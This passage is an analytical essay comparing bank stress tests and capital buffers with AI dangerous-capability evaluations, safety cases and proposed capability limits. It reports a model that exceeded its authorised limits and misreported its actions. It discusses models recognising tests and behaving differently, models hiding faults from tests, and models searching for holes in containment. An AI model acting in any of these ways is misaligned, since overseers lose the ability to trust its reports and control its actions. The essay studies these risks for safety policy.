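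A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss, whether the loss comes from mortgages or from fraud. Bank supervisors have long records of how loans perform in recessions, and in their 2009 stress tests they assumed a higher loss rate on loans than banks had suffered in the 1930s. By contrast, an AI model's robustness score of 0.62 does not convert into an amount of harm, and nobody has evidence that 0.75 would be enough.

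Mehta notes that AI has no accounts for auditors to balance and no market that continually reprices each company's risk, and he considers the objection that his ratios could give false assurance. He proposes trials that could prove the measures wrong before anyone relies on them. This is reasonable for faults that trials can reveal, but a trial cannot safely include the irrecoverable failure that the measures are supposed to prevent.

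Mehta's buffers also work differently from bank capital. They consist of extra testing and tighter restrictions, which make a failure less likely or limit its reach. The closest AI equivalent of capital is a barrier that works whatever the model is trying to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends one such barrier, which is to train the most advanced models without live internet access. Unlike a bank's losses, however, a capable model may search for and find a hole in the barrier.

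Bank stress tests and AI tests differ most in how they produce results. Supervisors calculate a bank's losses from its loans, and a mortgage is no less likely to default because someone is testing the bank. Managers can still make the results look better. Researchers found that tested banks paid out less to shareholders than other banks in the quarter before a test, and more at other times. But AI developers mostly have to watch what a model does, and a model may recognise the test and behave differently. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests and set a level at which they must stop. A method that judged a model from its internal workings would be closer to a bank stress test, if researchers could make it reliable.

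### Capability evaluations and safety cases

Developers already run some dangerous-capability evaluations before a failure to test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into protected computers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve company policies for managing such risks, and all three that it compares call for evaluations during training and before and after release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too.

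These evaluations measure how much harm a model could do, much as a supervisor measures how much a bank has lent to property developers. Whether the model would do that harm is a separate question. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026, failed on that question. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model exceeded its authorised limits and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. OpenAI cancelled a valuable product because of internal tests, so advance testing can have real consequences in AI.

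A safety case goes further than a single test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to give positive reasons for thinking the system is safe, rather than wait for a regulator to find a fault. Other industries with dangerous technology have long used safety cases.

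OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a reinforcement-learning run continues on a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The documents would cover how training discourages misbehaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee would write a dissent that looks for gaps, and each senior reviewer could veto the run. If nobody answered an urgent alert in time, training would pause automatically.

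| | Bank stress test | Capability evaluation | OpenAI's safety case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people examine | Whether a bank would survive a given slump | Whether a model could cause serious harm | Whether a training run is acceptably safe |
| Who decides the result | The supervisor | Usually the developer | The developer's senior staff |
| What follows a bad result | Lower payouts or more capital | Stronger safeguards, or no release | The run does not start, or stops |

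The middle row shows the main weakness of the AI versions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. The vetoes would improve on this, but the people who hold them work for a company that loses time and money when they use them. OpenAI's guidelines also cover only training, so use of the finished model would need separate rules.

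Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that a safety case normally begins by drawing a boundary between the system and its surroundings, then describes the conditions in which the system will operate. Long doubts that engineers know how to apply these methods to advanced AI. For example, if a safety case had described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as working inside a sealed test environment, it would have left out the conditions in which they did the harm.

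On 1 December 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* reported that OpenAI's leaders wanted the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as alignment methods improved. These limits resemble a safety margin because they would hold capability below the level at which people can no longer understand or correct a system.

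OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A better predictor is usually more capable, but the company's chief scientist has acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Capital ratios had similar faults and were still useful, but supervisors could inspect a bank's loans, whereas outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures.

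### What this changes in the argument

If tests and margins work, developers can learn without waiting for a failure. They can find a fault in a small model, keep a larger one behind barriers until they understand the fault, and refuse to continue if the evidence is poor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did a version of this in August 2026, when it held back its largest training run while it gathered evidence about alignment from smaller runs. The developers still learn by trial, but they choose trials in which an error does little damage.

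David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, does not think the company has got this far. When he resigned in October 2026, he wrote that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection. He also said that current tests cannot guarantee how a model will behave after release, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. But nuclear engineers learned partly from accidents too. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was survivable, so American operators were able to respond by improving control-room training and setting up a body to share lessons between plants.

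The benefit of advance testing depends on which failures it catches. In the earlier invented example, in which half of all serious failures were irrecoverable, the risk of ruin over ten rounds was about 40 per cent. If tests caught nine in ten failures of every kind, the risk would fall to about 5 per cent. If they caught nine in ten recoverable failures but only half of the irrecoverable ones, perhaps because a deceptive model hides its worst faults best, the risk would be about 22 per cent. Developers could measure how often tests miss recoverable failures, because those failures would show up later, but they could not measure the rate for irrecoverable failures this way, because the first one missed would be the disaster the tests were meant to prevent.
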